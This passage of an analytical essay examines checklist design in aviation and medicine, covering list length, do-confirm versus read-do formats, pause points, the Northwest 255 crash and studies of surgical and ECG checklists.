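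This result supports both sides of the dispute, but it is weak evidence. Rousey and Sharma give no figures for how many problems people missed or how far they got. The longer lists also had more specific questions, so length was not the only difference. Participants commented on the wording and on the number of items that did not apply to the site they were reviewing, and either could have made them give up. The shortest list, at 25 items, was longer than most flight deck lists, and nobody used a list often enough for it to become automatic.

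As a solution, Rousey and Sharma proposed a checklist that adapts to the job. The user would first answer a few questions, such as whether the site has input forms or a menu, and would then see only the items that apply. This would let a designer keep detailed questions without making everyone read all of them, but a wrong answer at the start could hide a whole group of items. They presented the idea as a next step and had not yet tested it.

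### Where the numerical rules come from

One popular rule limits a checklist to between five and nine items, and another to no more than 60 to 90 seconds. Both appear in Gawande's account of visiting Boorman at Boeing, in *The Checklist Factory*, a chapter of *The Checklist Manifesto*. Gawande presents the first as a rule of thumb that some people use, and attributes it to the limit of working memory. Boorman did not think anyone had to follow it strictly, because a crew might have twenty seconds in one situation and several minutes in another.

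The range of five to nine items matches Miller's seven plus or minus two, but Miller was estimating how much people can hold in mind at once. A pilot reading from a card only has to remember the current item and their place on the list. The limit matters more when people run a list from memory, which they are not supposed to do, or put off several items and have to remember to return to them. Degani and Wiener used Miller's work to support grouping items and did not derive a maximum length from it.

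The time limit came from Boorman's experience. He told Gawande that after about 60 to 90 seconds at one pause point, a checklist often starts to distract people from other work, and they take shortcuts and miss steps. Gawande cites no study for either number, but Boeing's staff did spend hours timing pilots in simulators and trimming the lists. The three lists that Gawande ran before taxiing in a simulated Boeing 777 had four to six items and took perhaps thirty seconds each. He doesn't say whether crews caught more wrong settings with the trimmed versions.

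Gawande's team then applied the same approach to surgery. They timed each draft, aiming for about a minute at each of the three pauses, and removed lines until it fitted. Gawande writes that there was nothing "particularly scientific" about how they chose what to cut. The final list had 19 checks, with seven at each of the first two pauses and five at the last. In its manual, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2009) links use of the checklist to fewer deaths and complications. That supports using the list, but it doesn't show that 19 checks work better than 12 or 30.

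Items are also hard to count. The first question on the surgical list asks whether the patient has confirmed their identity, the site of the operation, the procedure and their consent. This could count as one item or four. A designer who has to keep a list below ten items can combine questions, but the user then has just as much to check and can more easily miss part of it. Berman saw pilots leave out parts of multi-part answers or run them together. He and Dismukes recommend fewer combined items and a separate response for each part, which would make some lists longer on paper.

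### Why lists grow

Checklists tend to get longer with use. Thomassen and colleagues interviewed eight people with 10 to 30 years of checklist experience in six organisations, including a nuclear power station, an offshore drilling company and a submarine training centre. All eight considered it crucial to keep lists short. One warned against adding items whenever someone, often an inexperienced person, asks for a more complete list: "Too many additions may result in a long and useless checklist".

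These people knew their subject well but had not measured the effect of length. They judged a checklist mainly by whether serious accidents stopped after its introduction. Such accidents are rare with any checklist, so they could hardly tell from this whether a shorter one would have done better.

Degani and Wiener describe how one item got onto a checklist. An airline's Boeing 757s twice landed with flight attendants standing in the aisle. The airline used the no-smoking sign as the signal for attendants to prepare the cabin, and the sign came on automatically when the landing gear went down. Afterward, the government inspector told the airline to have pilots switch the sign on by hand and added this to the before-landing checklist, which gave pilots another task during one of the busiest parts of the flight.

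Degani and Wiener warned that a checklist can become a "dumping site" for problems of this kind. A new item lets managers show regulators that they have dealt with a problem. Some managers seemed to want a very long list mainly to assure themselves that crews had done everything, and to satisfy legal requirements. Degani and Wiener also wrote that company lawyers would always rather include a doubtful item than leave it out. Each addition may solve the immediate problem, but pilots come to take the whole list less seriously.

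Removing an item is harder to justify than adding one, because investigators can point to the missing line if an accident follows, but nobody can trace an accident to the little attention an extra line takes from the crew. Degani and Wiener similarly argued that the success of a short checklist is difficult to measure in everyday flying and even harder to defend after an accident.

New equipment also adds items. Pope (1991) notes in *Checklists* that lists grew as aircraft became more complex, and that some corporate crews coped by running the complete list on the first flight of the day and a shortened one on later flights. The older airliners with 76 items in the morning and 37 at later stops used a similar arrangement. This saves time, but someone has to decide which checks can safely be left out of the later flights.

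A limit of nine items or 90 seconds can be useful even though little evidence supports those exact numbers. Anyone who proposes a new item must then also say which existing item should go and defend that choice to the people who use the list, whereas without a limit they would need only one argument for the addition.

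## Should the list guide the work or confirm it afterwards?

With a do-confirm checklist, the crew does the work from memory and then checks it against the list. With a read-do checklist, the crew carries out each item as someone reads it out. A do-confirm list can safely leave out more items because the crew has already done the work by the time they use it. If two airlines used the same card in these two ways, their crews would miss different mistakes.

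Suppose a first officer has four jobs after engine start: switching on the anti-ice, the fuel pumps and a hydraulic pump, then shutting down the auxiliary power unit. With do-confirm, the first officer works from memory and starts by switching on the anti-ice. A mechanic then calls on the intercom. After answering, the first officer forgets the fuel pumps and does the other two jobs. When the captain reads "Fuel pumps?" from the card, the first officer looks up, sees that they are off and switches them on.

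With read-do, the mechanic calls just after the captain has read out the anti-ice item. The captain looks back at the card, accidentally skips the line for the fuel pumps and reads "Hydraulic pump." The first officer switches it on and shuts down the auxiliary power unit, and the captain announces that the checklist is complete. The fuel pumps are still off, and no later step would reveal this to the crew.

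With do-confirm, the pumps would stay off only if the first officer forgot them and the captain then skipped the same line. Degani and Wiener valued this set-up redundancy. The advantage of read-do is that the first officer doesn't have to remember the pumps.

| Mistake | Do-confirm | Read-do |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot forgets a step | The crew finds out, if the step is on the list | The reader supplies the reminder |
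| The reader skips a line | No harm if the pilot has already done the step | Nobody does the step |
| The pilot sets a control wrongly | The pilot gets a second look at it | Only a colleague who is watching will notice |
| The crew forgets the whole list | The pilot has done the work, but nobody checks it | Nobody does the work |

Which format is safer depends on how well the pilot remembers the procedure. Suppose again, with invented figures, that a crew using do-confirm, with a flow and then a careful check, misses a familiar step once in 100,000 times. A crew using read-do that skips a line once in 1,000 times would miss the step 100 times as often. Now suppose the pilot has seldom practised the procedure and forgets one step in five under stress, and the crew overlooks one in ten of those omissions during the check. Do-confirm now leaves one step in 50 undone. Read-do leaves only one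 in 100 undone, even if stress makes the crew skip lines ten times as often.

### What the FAA tells its inspectors

Airlines have traditionally used do-confirm checklists for routine work and read-do checklists for emergencies. The FAA's guidance to the inspectors who approve checklists, excerpted in Albright's *checklist philosophy*, supports this division. The FAA calls do-confirm "do-verify". Its version of read-do is "challenge-do-verify", in which one crew member names an action before anyone takes it, and the crew then carries it out and verifies it.

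According to the FAA, do-verify lets pilots work quickly from memory and on separate tasks, which balances the workload. Challenge-do-verify is slower to adapt because the crew must take one item at a time in a fixed order. But it keeps both pilots involved, and the second pilot can object before the first one moves a switch.

FAA inspectors may approve either method for normal checklists. For emergencies and malfunctions, they should not accept do-verify unless the operator has "substantial evidence" that it works. The FAA reasons that crews seldom use these lists and do not know them well, that many of the procedures are hard to turn into a memorable flow, and that working through the lists together helps pilots cope with stress. PRISM's *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023), a briefing for aircraft operators, includes the same restriction.

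The FAA tells inspectors that do-verify has a higher inherent risk of a missed item. This seems to contradict the case for set-up redundancy, since do-verify gives the crew two chances to get each item right. Both claims can be true, because a crew that answers the list from memory loses the second chance. The FAA's version of read-do also has a second person verify each action, a check that a pilot working alone from a list would not have. The FAA gives no figures for the difference in risk.

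The FAA also tells inspectors that crews should tie changes like lowering the landing gear to events in the flight, such as the start of the final descent, rather than depend on a checklist as the prompt. A crew that forgets the checklist will then still have lowered the gear.

Albright, who flew Gulfstream business jets, prefers challenge-do-verify for nearly all checklists and once compared the two methods. His colleagues rushed through the after-start flow from memory and then answered the list, usually without looking. He persuaded them to let him use challenge-do-verify while they kept using their own method. Theirs took 3 minutes 14 seconds on average, with occasional mistakes, and his took 2 minutes 55 seconds, with rare mistakes.

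This account compares the two formats directly, but it is an anecdote. Albright doesn't give the number of trials or count the mistakes, and he was using the method he favoured. His colleagues had also stopped making the second check. His result is therefore a good reason to distrust do-confirm when people skip the check, but it can't show how careful read-do compares with do-confirm done properly.

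He also argues that challenge-do-verify would have saved the seven people who died in 2014 when a Gulfstream IV tried to take off from Hanscom Field with its flight controls locked. By his own account, however, the pilots had apparently skipped all five checklists required between engine start and takeoff, and a different format helps only if the crew uses the checklist.

### How crews really use emergency lists

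The case for read-do in an emergency assumes the crew can find the right list and has time to follow it. In *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, Burian, a researcher at NASA, compares such assumptions with what crews do. She drew on interviews with more than 50 crew members who had been through emergencies or other abnormal events, observations of a similar number of pilots in simulators, and incident and accident reports. She also analysed checklists from more than 30 manufacturers and airlines.

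In 1988, an 18-foot section of the fuselage tore away from a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet. The crew landed 13 minutes later, having completed all or much of 17 checklists, largely from memory. They had time to consult the emergency lists only once, to look up a landing speed. The official format was read-do, but the crew relied on training and used the handbook as a reference.

A crew that has the list open may still run out of time. Canadian investigators estimated that the smoke and fire checklists used on Swissair Flight 111 in 1998 could have taken 30 minutes or more. The aircraft hit the sea about 20 minutes after the pilots first noticed an unusual smell. One manufacturer's paper checklist for an electrical failure was 12 pages long. Burian suggests that long lists include points where the crew can break off and concentrate on landing.

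Read-do also depends on choosing the right list. In simulators, crews often responded to a low oil pressure warning with the low oil pressure checklist, when the pressure had dropped because the engine had stopped. In 1980, the crew of a Saudi Arabian Airlines flight spent several minutes looking for the cargo fire checklist in the "Abnormal" section of their handbook, but it was in the "Emergency" section. All 301 people on board died. Burian recommends filing urgent checklists under every name and section where a pilot might look.

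Many pilots also start acting before they open the list. Burian describes simulator crews who first tried various actions from memory. Some of these actions helped them work out what was wrong, but others were checklist steps done without the checklist. A flight engineer on a Boeing 727 did this in 1996 after part of the air-conditioning system shut down. The checklist called for closing a valve that lets air out of the cabin, but the engineer opened it. The cabin rapidly lost pressure, and the engineer, the captain and a flight attendant briefly lost consciousness. Running the checklist afterwards could have identified the mistake but not prevented it.

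Some emergency procedures begin with steps so urgent that pilots must memorize them. Burian cites a study in which pilots made many errors recalling these steps even when they were not under stress. A few airlines have therefore printed the steps on a card within easy reach, so that pilots can use read-do for even the most urgent actions.

Burian identifies ways emergency lists fail, but she doesn't count how often each failure occurs or compare crews using the two formats. Her material also includes many flights that went badly. Her cases still support reading the list before acting when there is time, because pilots acting from memory sometimes made dangerous mistakes that were hard to reverse. But the cases also show that a list can guide a crew only after someone has correctly judged what kind of emergency it is.

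### How a confirming list turns into a do-list

On routine flights, do-confirm often fails in the opposite way, when pilots rely on the list for work they should already have done. This was the most common checklist deviation Berman saw, and crews corrected only one of the 48 cases.

Dismukes and Berman suggest pilots do this partly because a list may repeat nearly the whole flow, and partly to save time. Going through the same controls twice can feel pointless, especially when the second pass nearly always finds them correct. One aircraft manufacturer keeps its normal checklists short partly to discourage this habit.

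Repetition is a plausible explanation, but Dismukes and Berman did not compare the rates for lists that repeat the whole flow and lists that cover only part of it. Repetition is probably not the only cause, because pilots also usually ran the descent checklist as read-do, although it left out the instrument scan. The researchers took this as a sign that the procedure might not suit the conditions in which crews had to use it.

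The same checklist helps explain why colleagues so rarely intervene. The flying pilot calls for the list, and the other pilot is supposed to complete the flow and then run through the items. If the other pilot goes straight to the items, the flying pilot still gets a completed checklist. The only clue is that the other pilot did nothing between the call and the first item, and the flying pilot is busy with the descent.

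If an airline finds that most of its pilots use a confirming checklist to perform the steps, it could rewrite the checklist as a read-do list that includes every step, or move the procedure to a quieter time so that pilots can do the steps from memory and then check them. If it just kept "flow, then check" in the manual, managers would think crews were double-checking their work when most weren't.

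### Checking a diagnosis with and without a list

*Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions* (Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer, 2013) reports a more controlled test of the confirming list, in medicine. Fifteen cardiology fellows (doctors training as heart specialists) read electrocardiograms, which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity. The fellows had 8 to 11 years of experience reading them. The 18 tracings came from the difficult section of a textbook.

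The researchers were worried about "expertise reversal", in which a tool that helps beginners makes experts worse by interfering with their own methods. An experienced doctor often recognises a pattern at once, and going through a list while reading might disrupt this and take more mental effort. They expected a list to help if doctors used it only after reaching their own interpretation, and to cause more errors if doctors knew about it from the start.

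The checklist had five parts: calculate the heart rate, scan the whole strip to confirm the rhythm, consider whether each heart chamber is enlarged, look for signs of poor blood supply, and check the time intervals. The fellows first read 12 tracings in their usual way. They then rechecked six of them without the checklist and the other six with it. Finally, they used the checklist while reading and verifying six new tracings. Two experts who didn't know which method a fellow had used counted each missed or wrong diagnosis as an error.

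| Task | Errors per tracing before | Errors per tracing after |
|---|---|---|
| Read 12 tracings as usual | – | 1.58 |
| Recheck six of them without a list | 1.66 | 1.63 |
| Recheck the other six with the list | 1.51 | 1.21 |
| Read six new tracings with the list | – | 1.08 |

Rechecking with the list corrected a net 19.2 per cent of the errors, compared with 1.8 per cent without it. Without the list, the fellows improved 8 of 89 interpretations and worsened 7. With it, they improved 19 and worsened 4. Asking these experts to check again therefore made almost no difference overall unless they had the list, which helped them make better changes but still left most of the errors uncorrected.

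The harm that Sibbald and colleagues had predicted did not appear. When the fellows used the list from the start, they made 1.08 errors per tracing, fewer than the 1.58 in their ordinary readings. They also did not report significantly more mental effort when they used a list.

This second result is weaker than the first. The fellows always completed the four tasks in the same order, so that nobody would use the list before a task that called for it. By the time they read the last six tracings, they had practised on the others and had just used the list to recheck six of them. The last six may also have been easier, and nobody read them without a list for comparison. The fellows were also used to systematic checking, and said they normally used something like a checklist for about two-thirds of their readings.

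The comparison between the two kinds of recheck is fairer, since both sets of tracings began with similar numbers of errors. But the fellows always did the recheck without the list first, and they spent longer when they had it, at 63 seconds per tracing against 35. Sibbald and colleagues concluded that a longer check alone would not have produced the benefit, but their experiment can't settle this because it didn't keep checking time equal. Fifteen people is also a small sample, and their 89 interpretations in each condition were not independent.

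A follow-up, *Finding and fixing mistakes* (Sibbald, De Bruin and van Merrienboer, 2014), found a much smaller effect. In it, 44 medical students and doctors each read ten tracings and then rechecked their answers with a six-question list. They corrected 6.0 per cent of their errors. Novices corrected 8.0 per cent and the eight experts 3.0 per cent, but the experts' figure was so uncertain that the true benefit could have been zero. The experts spent about 20 seconds on each recheck, a third of the time in the earlier experiment. They may have checked less thoroughly, although the tracings and the people were also different.

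Sibbald and colleagues argued in the second paper that the timing of the list matters most, because an earlier study of people using a checklist while deciding had not found the same benefit. But everyone in the second experiment used the list afterwards, so it did not test timing. Their first experiment doesn't favour do-confirm either. The fellows were left with 1.21 errors per tracing when they checked afterwards and 1.08 when they had the list from the start, but the two groups read different tracings, so the formats can't be compared on those numbers. A fair test would assign the same tracings at random to people using the list during or after their reading, and give both groups the same total time.

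### What must come before a confirming list

Emergency doctors, like pilots, must choose whether to use a checklist to guide their work or confirm it afterwards. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* (Dryver, Olsson de Capretz and colleagues, 2023) sets out a plan for studying checklist use with critically ill patients at a Swedish hospital. The team would first assess the patient and settle on a treatment plan without the manual. A nurse would then ask which checklist to display, and then read out each possible treatment or diagnosis. For each treatment, the nurse would record whether the team had already given it, considered it unsuitable, or was adding it because of the list.

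Dryver and colleagues chose do-confirm as the default partly because it lets them measure what the list contributes. If a team has already committed to a plan, anything it adds after reading the list is something it had missed. With read-do, nobody can know what the team would have remembered unaided. They thought read-do might suit an actual crisis better, and they allowed the doctor in charge to ask for it. The protocol contains no results, and the planned study would not include a randomized comparison of the two formats.

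In each of these settings, do-confirm depends on people completing a first step without the list. The pilot sets the controls, the cardiology fellow writes down a diagnosis, or the resuscitation team agrees on a plan, and then they check that work against the list. If they open the list first, it may still be useful as a guide, but they have no earlier result to confirm.

Doing the work without the list first doesn't guarantee a fresh look afterwards. The fellows in Sibbald's experiments were checking their own conclusions, and pilots often verify switches that they set themselves a minute earlier. Sibbald and colleagues suggest that the list helped because it took the fellows through the evidence in a different way, and that repeating their usual approach would probably have missed the same things. They did not test this explanation, but it points to a weakness in checklists that exactly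 retrace a flow. Making the second check more independent is a separate problem, and the solution depends partly on what the items require the user to do.

Anyone who reviews another person's work must also think the problem through independently before using a confirming list. Reading the finished draft may not be enough for an approving leader, who can follow the whole argument without forming a separate view of what the document should conclude.

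## When should the pause come, and what makes it a real stop?

A confirming list is useful only if the crew stops to run it, and somebody usually has to remember to do that. On most flight decks, the pilot flying the aircraft calls for each list. Degani and Wiener point out that this pilot has to judge when the crew is ready and remember whether they finished the previous list.

Many pilots remember to start a checklist through personal habits that are not part of the airline's procedures. When the passenger doors close, they think of the before-start list. Permission to taxi reminds them of the taxi list, and the line where aircraft wait before entering the runway reminds them of the before-takeoff list. If a cue doesn't occur on a particular flight, or the pilot is too busy to notice it, the crew can miss the whole list.

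A pause point is meant to replace the private cue with a moment everyone knows about. A designer has to choose a moment that people will recognise and can't easily pass without stopping, and that leaves time to correct a mistake. These aims can conflict, as they did at Detroit in 1987.

### How the crew of Flight 255 missed a whole list

At Northwest, the first officer extended the flaps soon after the aircraft began to taxi, without waiting for an order. The captain then called for the taxi checklist, which began with the flaps, and both pilots checked the setting and said it aloud. If the captain was slow to call, the first officer was supposed to ask. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988), Northwest pilots usually finished the checklist within a minute or two of moving.

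The crew of Flight 255 received permission to taxi just before 8:35 in the evening. The first officer was listening to recorded airport information at about the time he would normally have set the flaps. The airport had just changed runways, and the crew's paperwork covered only the old ones. The captain asked whether the aircraft was light enough for the new runway, the shortest of the three available, and the first officer looked it up in a manual. The captain then missed a turn, and a controller had to give them another route. Meanwhile, someone mentioned the takeoff speeds and the captain mentioned the trim setting. Both were items on the taxi checklist, but nobody called for the list.

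The pilots of Northwest 255 had been taxiing for nearly five minutes by the time they had sorted out the runway, according to *Northwest 255 at DTW* (Lauber, 1989). Lauber was a psychologist and a member of the safety board, which believed that the pilots thought they had already done the checklist. They had passed the part of the airport where they normally ran it, and in their experience the flaps were always set by then.

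The pilots had time to discover the mistake. They spent about a minute chatting about other aircraft they could see. A controller then told them to wait on the runway, and nearly two minutes passed before they were free to take off. They went through the four-item before-takeoff checklist, but it did not include the flaps.

The flaps had been on the before-takeoff list until eight months earlier. Crews used to taxi with the flaps at one setting and change it before takeoff. In 1985, the airline started having them select the takeoff setting at the beginning of the taxi, which saved a step near the runway. It added the flaps to the taxi list and temporarily kept them on the before-takeoff list too. In December 1986, with the FAA's approval, it removed them from the before-takeoff list.

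As the takeoff began, the automatic throttle would not engage because the crew had not set one of the aircraft's computers, another item on the taxi checklist. The captain found the problem and continued the takeoff. The takeoff warning should have alerted the crew to the flaps, but it had no electrical power, for reasons the investigators could not establish. The aircraft hit a light pole 14 seconds after leaving the ground.

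The NTSB also found that the captain had left the first officer to start most of the checklists. Of the four lists due before takeoff, the captain called for only one, and only after the first officer had read out its first item. When other work distracted the first officer, nobody else was keeping track of the checklists.

The board thought the taxi list was especially easy to miss. A crew must run the before-start and before-takeoff lists before it can move to the next stage, but it can run the taxi list at any time between leaving the gate and reaching the runway, and no particular event prompts it to do so.

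Degani and Wiener later recommended completing critical lists, such as the taxi list, well before takeoff. Northwest's taxi list was already done early, with the most critical item at the top. An early list leaves plenty of time to correct a mistake, but the cue to start it may be weak. Reaching the edge of the runway is a much stronger cue, but a list done there leaves less time for corrections.

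Lauber proposed tying each list to a definite event, such as leaving the parking area, and making one person clearly responsible for starting it. He also wanted crews to check killer items again in a separate step, which many airlines added after the Detroit crash. This combines an early check, which leaves time to fix a problem, with a late one that is harder to forget. It is a sensible response to the crash, but Lauber did not report testing it.

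Boeing has since automated one of these cues. Barshi (2021), in *Insight*, describes Boeing 777s that reached the runway with their flaps up. In some cases the after-start checklist was still on the screen because an interruption had kept the crew from calling up the before-takeoff list. On the newer 787, the before-takeoff list appears automatically when the aircraft nears its departure runway. Barshi doesn't say how much this reduced missed lists.

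### Forgotten lists and badly timed ones

On Berman's 60 flights, someone corrected 10 of the 13 forgotten checklists but only 4 of the 31 badly timed ones. If every flight had ten checklists, as one aircraft type at one of the airlines did, the crews should have run about 600. They would then have forgotten about 2 per cent, and a colleague's reminder would have reduced this to 0.5 per cent. The second pilot was therefore a fairly good safeguard against forgetting, but that safeguard failed at Detroit, where both pilots apparently believed the checklist was done.

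A badly timed checklist is harder to correct than a skipped one because the crew is still running it. Dismukes and Berman describe a captain who called for the taxi checklist as the aircraft approached a runway intersection, so the first officer looked down at the card when both pilots should have been looking outside. On another flight, the first officer should have called for a checklist at 18,000 feet during the descent but didn't remember until 10,000 feet, several minutes later.

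Dismukes and Berman attribute forgotten checklists to memory lapses, usually after a distraction or a change in the normal order of work. They attribute badly timed ones to poor management of competing tasks, and note that pilots receive little training in when to call for a checklist. The procedure itself was sometimes at fault. One approach checklist required crews to stop partway through and wait for the right moment to tell the flight attendants to sit down. The airline changed it during the study.

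### Leaving time to fix a mistake

Degani and Wiener explain bad timing with coupling, an idea they took from the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents. Two activities are tightly coupled when there is little slack between them, so that a delay in one quickly disrupts the other. A checklist by itself is loosely coupled, because a crew can stop halfway through and lose only time. It becomes tightly coupled when the crew runs it during something that can't wait.

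In one voluntary report, a captain started the takeoff while the flight engineer was still working through the before-takeoff checklist. The engineer finished when the aircraft was only 10 knots below the speed by which the crew must decide whether to stop. An aircraft accelerating like Flight 255 would gain those 10 knots in about three seconds, so if the last item had been wrong, the crew would have had almost no time to understand the problem and act on it. The person who filed the report thought the captain should have waited 30 seconds.

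Designers can create the same problem. Several airlines required crews to run the takeoff checklist on the runway or just before entering it. Pilots are then also listening to controllers, watching for aircraft about to land, monitoring their engines and preparing for takeoff. A crew that finds the flaps retracted may need only a few seconds to move them, but it also needs time to work out why they were retracted and whether anything else is wrong.

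Degani and Wiener therefore recommend moving critical checks earlier and leaving spare time in case the checklist takes longer than expected. They did not test how much time crews need.

Degani and Wiener also recommend a spoken completion call, such as "Taxi checklist complete", printed as the last item on the list. A paper card looks the same before and after the crew has used it, so this call may be the only way a distracted pilot learns that the list is finished. It also lets both pilots move on to other work. Of the airlines they studied, some printed the call on the card, some required it without printing it, and some did not use it.

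In principle, the call can also expose a forgotten list, because a pilot may notice that nobody has announced it complete. But this works only if crews make the call every time. Flight 255's crew announced only one list as complete before takeoff, so a missing call after the taxi list would not have seemed unusual.

### Deferred items and interruptions

A crew can start a list at the planned moment and still be unable to finish it, because some items depend on other people. In one case that Degani and Wiener reprint, a crew at Denver reached the fuel item on the preflight checklist before anyone had fuelled the aircraft. The pilots deferred the item, completed the rest of the list and took off. About ten minutes later, the second officer noticed that the aircraft had never been fuelled, and they returned to Denver.

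The person who reported this estimated that fuelling was still unfinished at the end of the preflight checklist on about 75 per cent of the airline's departures from Denver. Crews there regularly had to remember to go back to the fuel check, without a reminder from the paper card. Degani and Wiener recommend putting items in the order in which fuellers, gate agents and cabin crew finish their work. At Denver, the fuel check would have come later, when the answer would normally be available.

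Interruptions create a similar problem, but the crew can't plan for them. In 1983, both engines of a Republic Airlines MD-82 stopped at 35,000 feet over Utah, and the crew restarted them at 12,000 feet. Investigators found both main wing tanks empty, while the centre tank still held enough fuel to finish the flight.

The crew should have switched on the centre-tank pumps shortly after takeoff as part of the climb checklist. The captain called for the list during a turn, while the flaps and slats were still extended. The first officer was new to the aircraft and thought the captain wanted to keep them out for the turn. He planned to go through the list as far as the hydraulic pumps and wait there, since the crew needed those pumps to retract the flaps and slats.

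The first officer had completed the ignition item when the captain told him to retract the flaps and slats. A controller then told the crew to change radio frequency. The first officer did both and went back to the list. He later wrote that he might have left the centre-tank pumps off. At this airline, the pilot who was not flying ran the climb checklist alone, so nobody else was following it to notice a missed line.

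Lauber wanted procedures to require crews to restart a checklist after any interruption, within reason. Crews then don't have to remember their place, but restarting takes longer on a long list. Barshi adds that crews don't always have time to start again and often feel certain that they know where they stopped. They may be wrong if they are remembering an earlier flight.

When restarting isn't practical, Barshi suggests a physical reminder, such as keeping a finger on the last completed item or leaving the card between the throttles. But a reminder works only if the pilot looks at it at the right time. Dismukes and Berman saw several pilots turn on the taxi light after receiving permission to land, so they could later tell from the switch position whether they had it. Only one of them regularly checked the switch at a fixed point in the approach.

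### Does it help if work cannot continue?

The WHO surgical checklist has the best-known pause points outside aviation: the sign-in before anaesthesia, the time-out before the first incision and the sign-out before the patient leaves the room. Each comes before a step that makes mistakes harder to correct. A patient under anaesthesia can't say which operation they agreed to, a surgeon can't undo an incision, and a missing swab is harder to find once the patient has gone.

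A pause can block further work or only remind people to check. *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* (Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues, 2019) provides some evidence on how the two differ. It studied the University Hospital of Basel, which used a version of the checklist with a time-out and a sign-out. The hospital's rules allowed the surgeon to begin operating only after the time-out. The sign-out was also compulsory, but it came when the operation was nearly over and the staff had other work to go to.

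Observers watched 72 time-outs and 32 sign-outs in 2017. The teams confirmed each item of the time-out in 96 to 100 per cent of cases, except for the surgeon's opening call, which someone else usually made if the surgeon did not. Teams started and carried out the sign-out correctly in only 7 of the 32 cases. In the others, the surgeon or nurses had already left, or the anaesthetist was busy elsewhere. Teams confirmed the count of instruments, sponges and needles in 5 of the 32 sign-outs, although staff may have counted them at another time.

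This large difference is consistent with the idea that people observe a pause better when work can't continue without it, but the study did not test that idea. Everyone needed for the time-out was normally in the room because the operation was about to begin, which could explain the result even without a rule against starting. The observers also chose the operations for convenience, and some teams acknowledged the observers' presence. They recorded whether teams confirmed the items aloud, which doesn't show how carefully anyone checked them.

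The sign-out may also have no ideal time. Schwendimann and colleagues mention another study in which the surgeon had often left by the time the wound was closed, but the nurses had often not finished their final count before then. As with the fuel at Denver, people had to answer before the work was complete or remember to come back to it. A stricter rule would not solve this unless the hospital also changed when people finished their work or left the room.

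A fairer test would randomly assign operating teams to one of two versions of the same sign-out. In one, the patient could not leave until the team had finished the list. In the other, a nurse would only remind the team to do it. Researchers could compare how often teams completed the list, how many planted or naturally occurring errors they found, and how long patients waited. None of the studies described here made this comparison.

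Blocking work has drawbacks even when nothing is wrong. One person interviewed at Basel said the time-out took two to three minutes. With a median of seven people in the room, that would be about 14 to 21 minutes of staff time per operation. Others complained about having to cover irrelevant topics when they were in a hurry. A block may also encourage people to give the required answers quickly so they can get on with the work.

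A late block is particularly disruptive, and people may look for ways to avoid it. The takeoff warning on Northwest's MD-82s sometimes sounded because the trim setting was slightly off. The crew then had to abandon the takeoff, leave the runway and find the cause. To avoid this, some pilots briefly advanced a throttle while taxiing and took silence to mean that the aircraft was ready. The NTSB accepted that this could help find a wrong trim setting, but worried that pilots would think they had also tested the warning system. If the warning had failed, they would hear nothing whether the aircraft was ready or not.

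A leader's signature can block a document's release only if staff can't send the document out before the leader approves it. Staff did send out some AI-drafted court orders before approval. The leader also needs to read the draft early enough to send it back before the deadline.

### What pressure to finish does to the pause

Organisations can remove that time without changing the checklist. Degani and Wiener describe how US airlines, facing stronger competition after deregulation in 1978, scheduled short stops between flights. The government also published rankings of their punctuality. Tight schedules use aircraft efficiently but leave crews less time to recover from a problem. Degani and Wiener thought this pressure encouraged pilots to rush checklists or treat them as less important than leaving on time.

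Flight 255 left the gate 33 minutes late. Bad weather threatened to delay it further, and its final destination in California had a night-time curfew. Lauber had no doubt that such pressures affected the pilots, but he accepted that nobody could prove it. Northwest had already instructed captains in its manual to allow enough time for checklists and had described undue haste as unnecessary and undesirable, but these instructions did not give the crew any more time.

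Dismukes and Berman cite an NTSB study of accidents attributed to crew error, in which 55 per cent of the flights were running late, considerably more than in a comparison group of flights without accidents. This seems to conflict with the findings from Berman's flights, where late and punctual crews did not differ significantly.

These findings can both be true. Only 15 of the observed flights were late and 42 were on time, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Lateness is also a poor measure of hurry. A crew that cannot make up a delay may work calmly, while one that is still on time may rush to stay on time. Most deviations that Berman recorded were harmless, whereas the accident study covered the rare flights on which several things went wrong together. Bad weather or a mechanical fault can also both delay a flight and make an accident more likely, even if the pilots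 never hurry.

Degani and Wiener recommend making crews aware that production pressure can affect their checklists. Dismukes and Berman also want airlines to examine their own decisions, such as how much time they allow between flights. They suggest using safety reports and flight data to find the procedures and airports where crews are most often rushed or interrupted, and changing the procedures there. An airline that tells its pilots to slow down but rewards them mainly for leaving on time gives them conflicting instructions.

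## Which items belong on the list, and how should they be worded?

Pausing for a checklist at the right moment achieves little if the list covers the wrong things or if people can answer it without looking. The first candidates for the list are the "killer items", any one of which can lead to an accident if omitted. Degani and Wiener's examples include the flaps and slats, and the trim of the stabilizer (the horizontal part of the tail).

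Shipping has killer items too. On 6 March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open. As the ship gathered speed outside the harbour, water flooded the lower car deck and the ship capsized, killing nearly 200 people. Degani and Wiener attribute the deaths to one item being omitted from the pre-departure check.

Degani and Wiener also thought that no single failure would have caused the Detroit crash. The missed checklist, the dead warning system and the breakdown in how the pilots divided their duties had to coincide. The word "alone" in the definition is still accurate if it refers only to the state of the aircraft. An airliner with its flaps retracted may be unable to climb even if everything else on board is in order. A designer has to consider separately whether somebody will notice the flaps in time.

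In *The Checklist Manifesto*, Gawande defines a killer item as a step that is dangerous to skip and that people sometimes skip anyway. Raising the nose at takeoff is vital, for example, but pilots don't need a checklist to remember it. In *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b*, Conroy, Faught and colleagues (2023) give similar advice to clinics that use radiation. They recommend that checklists focus on critical tasks that people often miss and that could do the patient the most harm if left undone.

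Boeing's 1985 manual for the 757, which Degani and Wiener quote, had a different rule. It limited the normal checklist to steps whose omission would directly harm normal operation, and left out anything the aircraft's alerting system would report. This rule accounts for other safeguards but not for how often crews forget a step.

### A test for including an item

These rules suggest three questions about any proposed item. How bad would it be if someone skipped it? How often do people skip it? Would anything else reveal the omission in time? The fuel check at Denver came up before anyone had fuelled the aircraft, which suggests also asking whether the crew can check the item when they reach it on the list.

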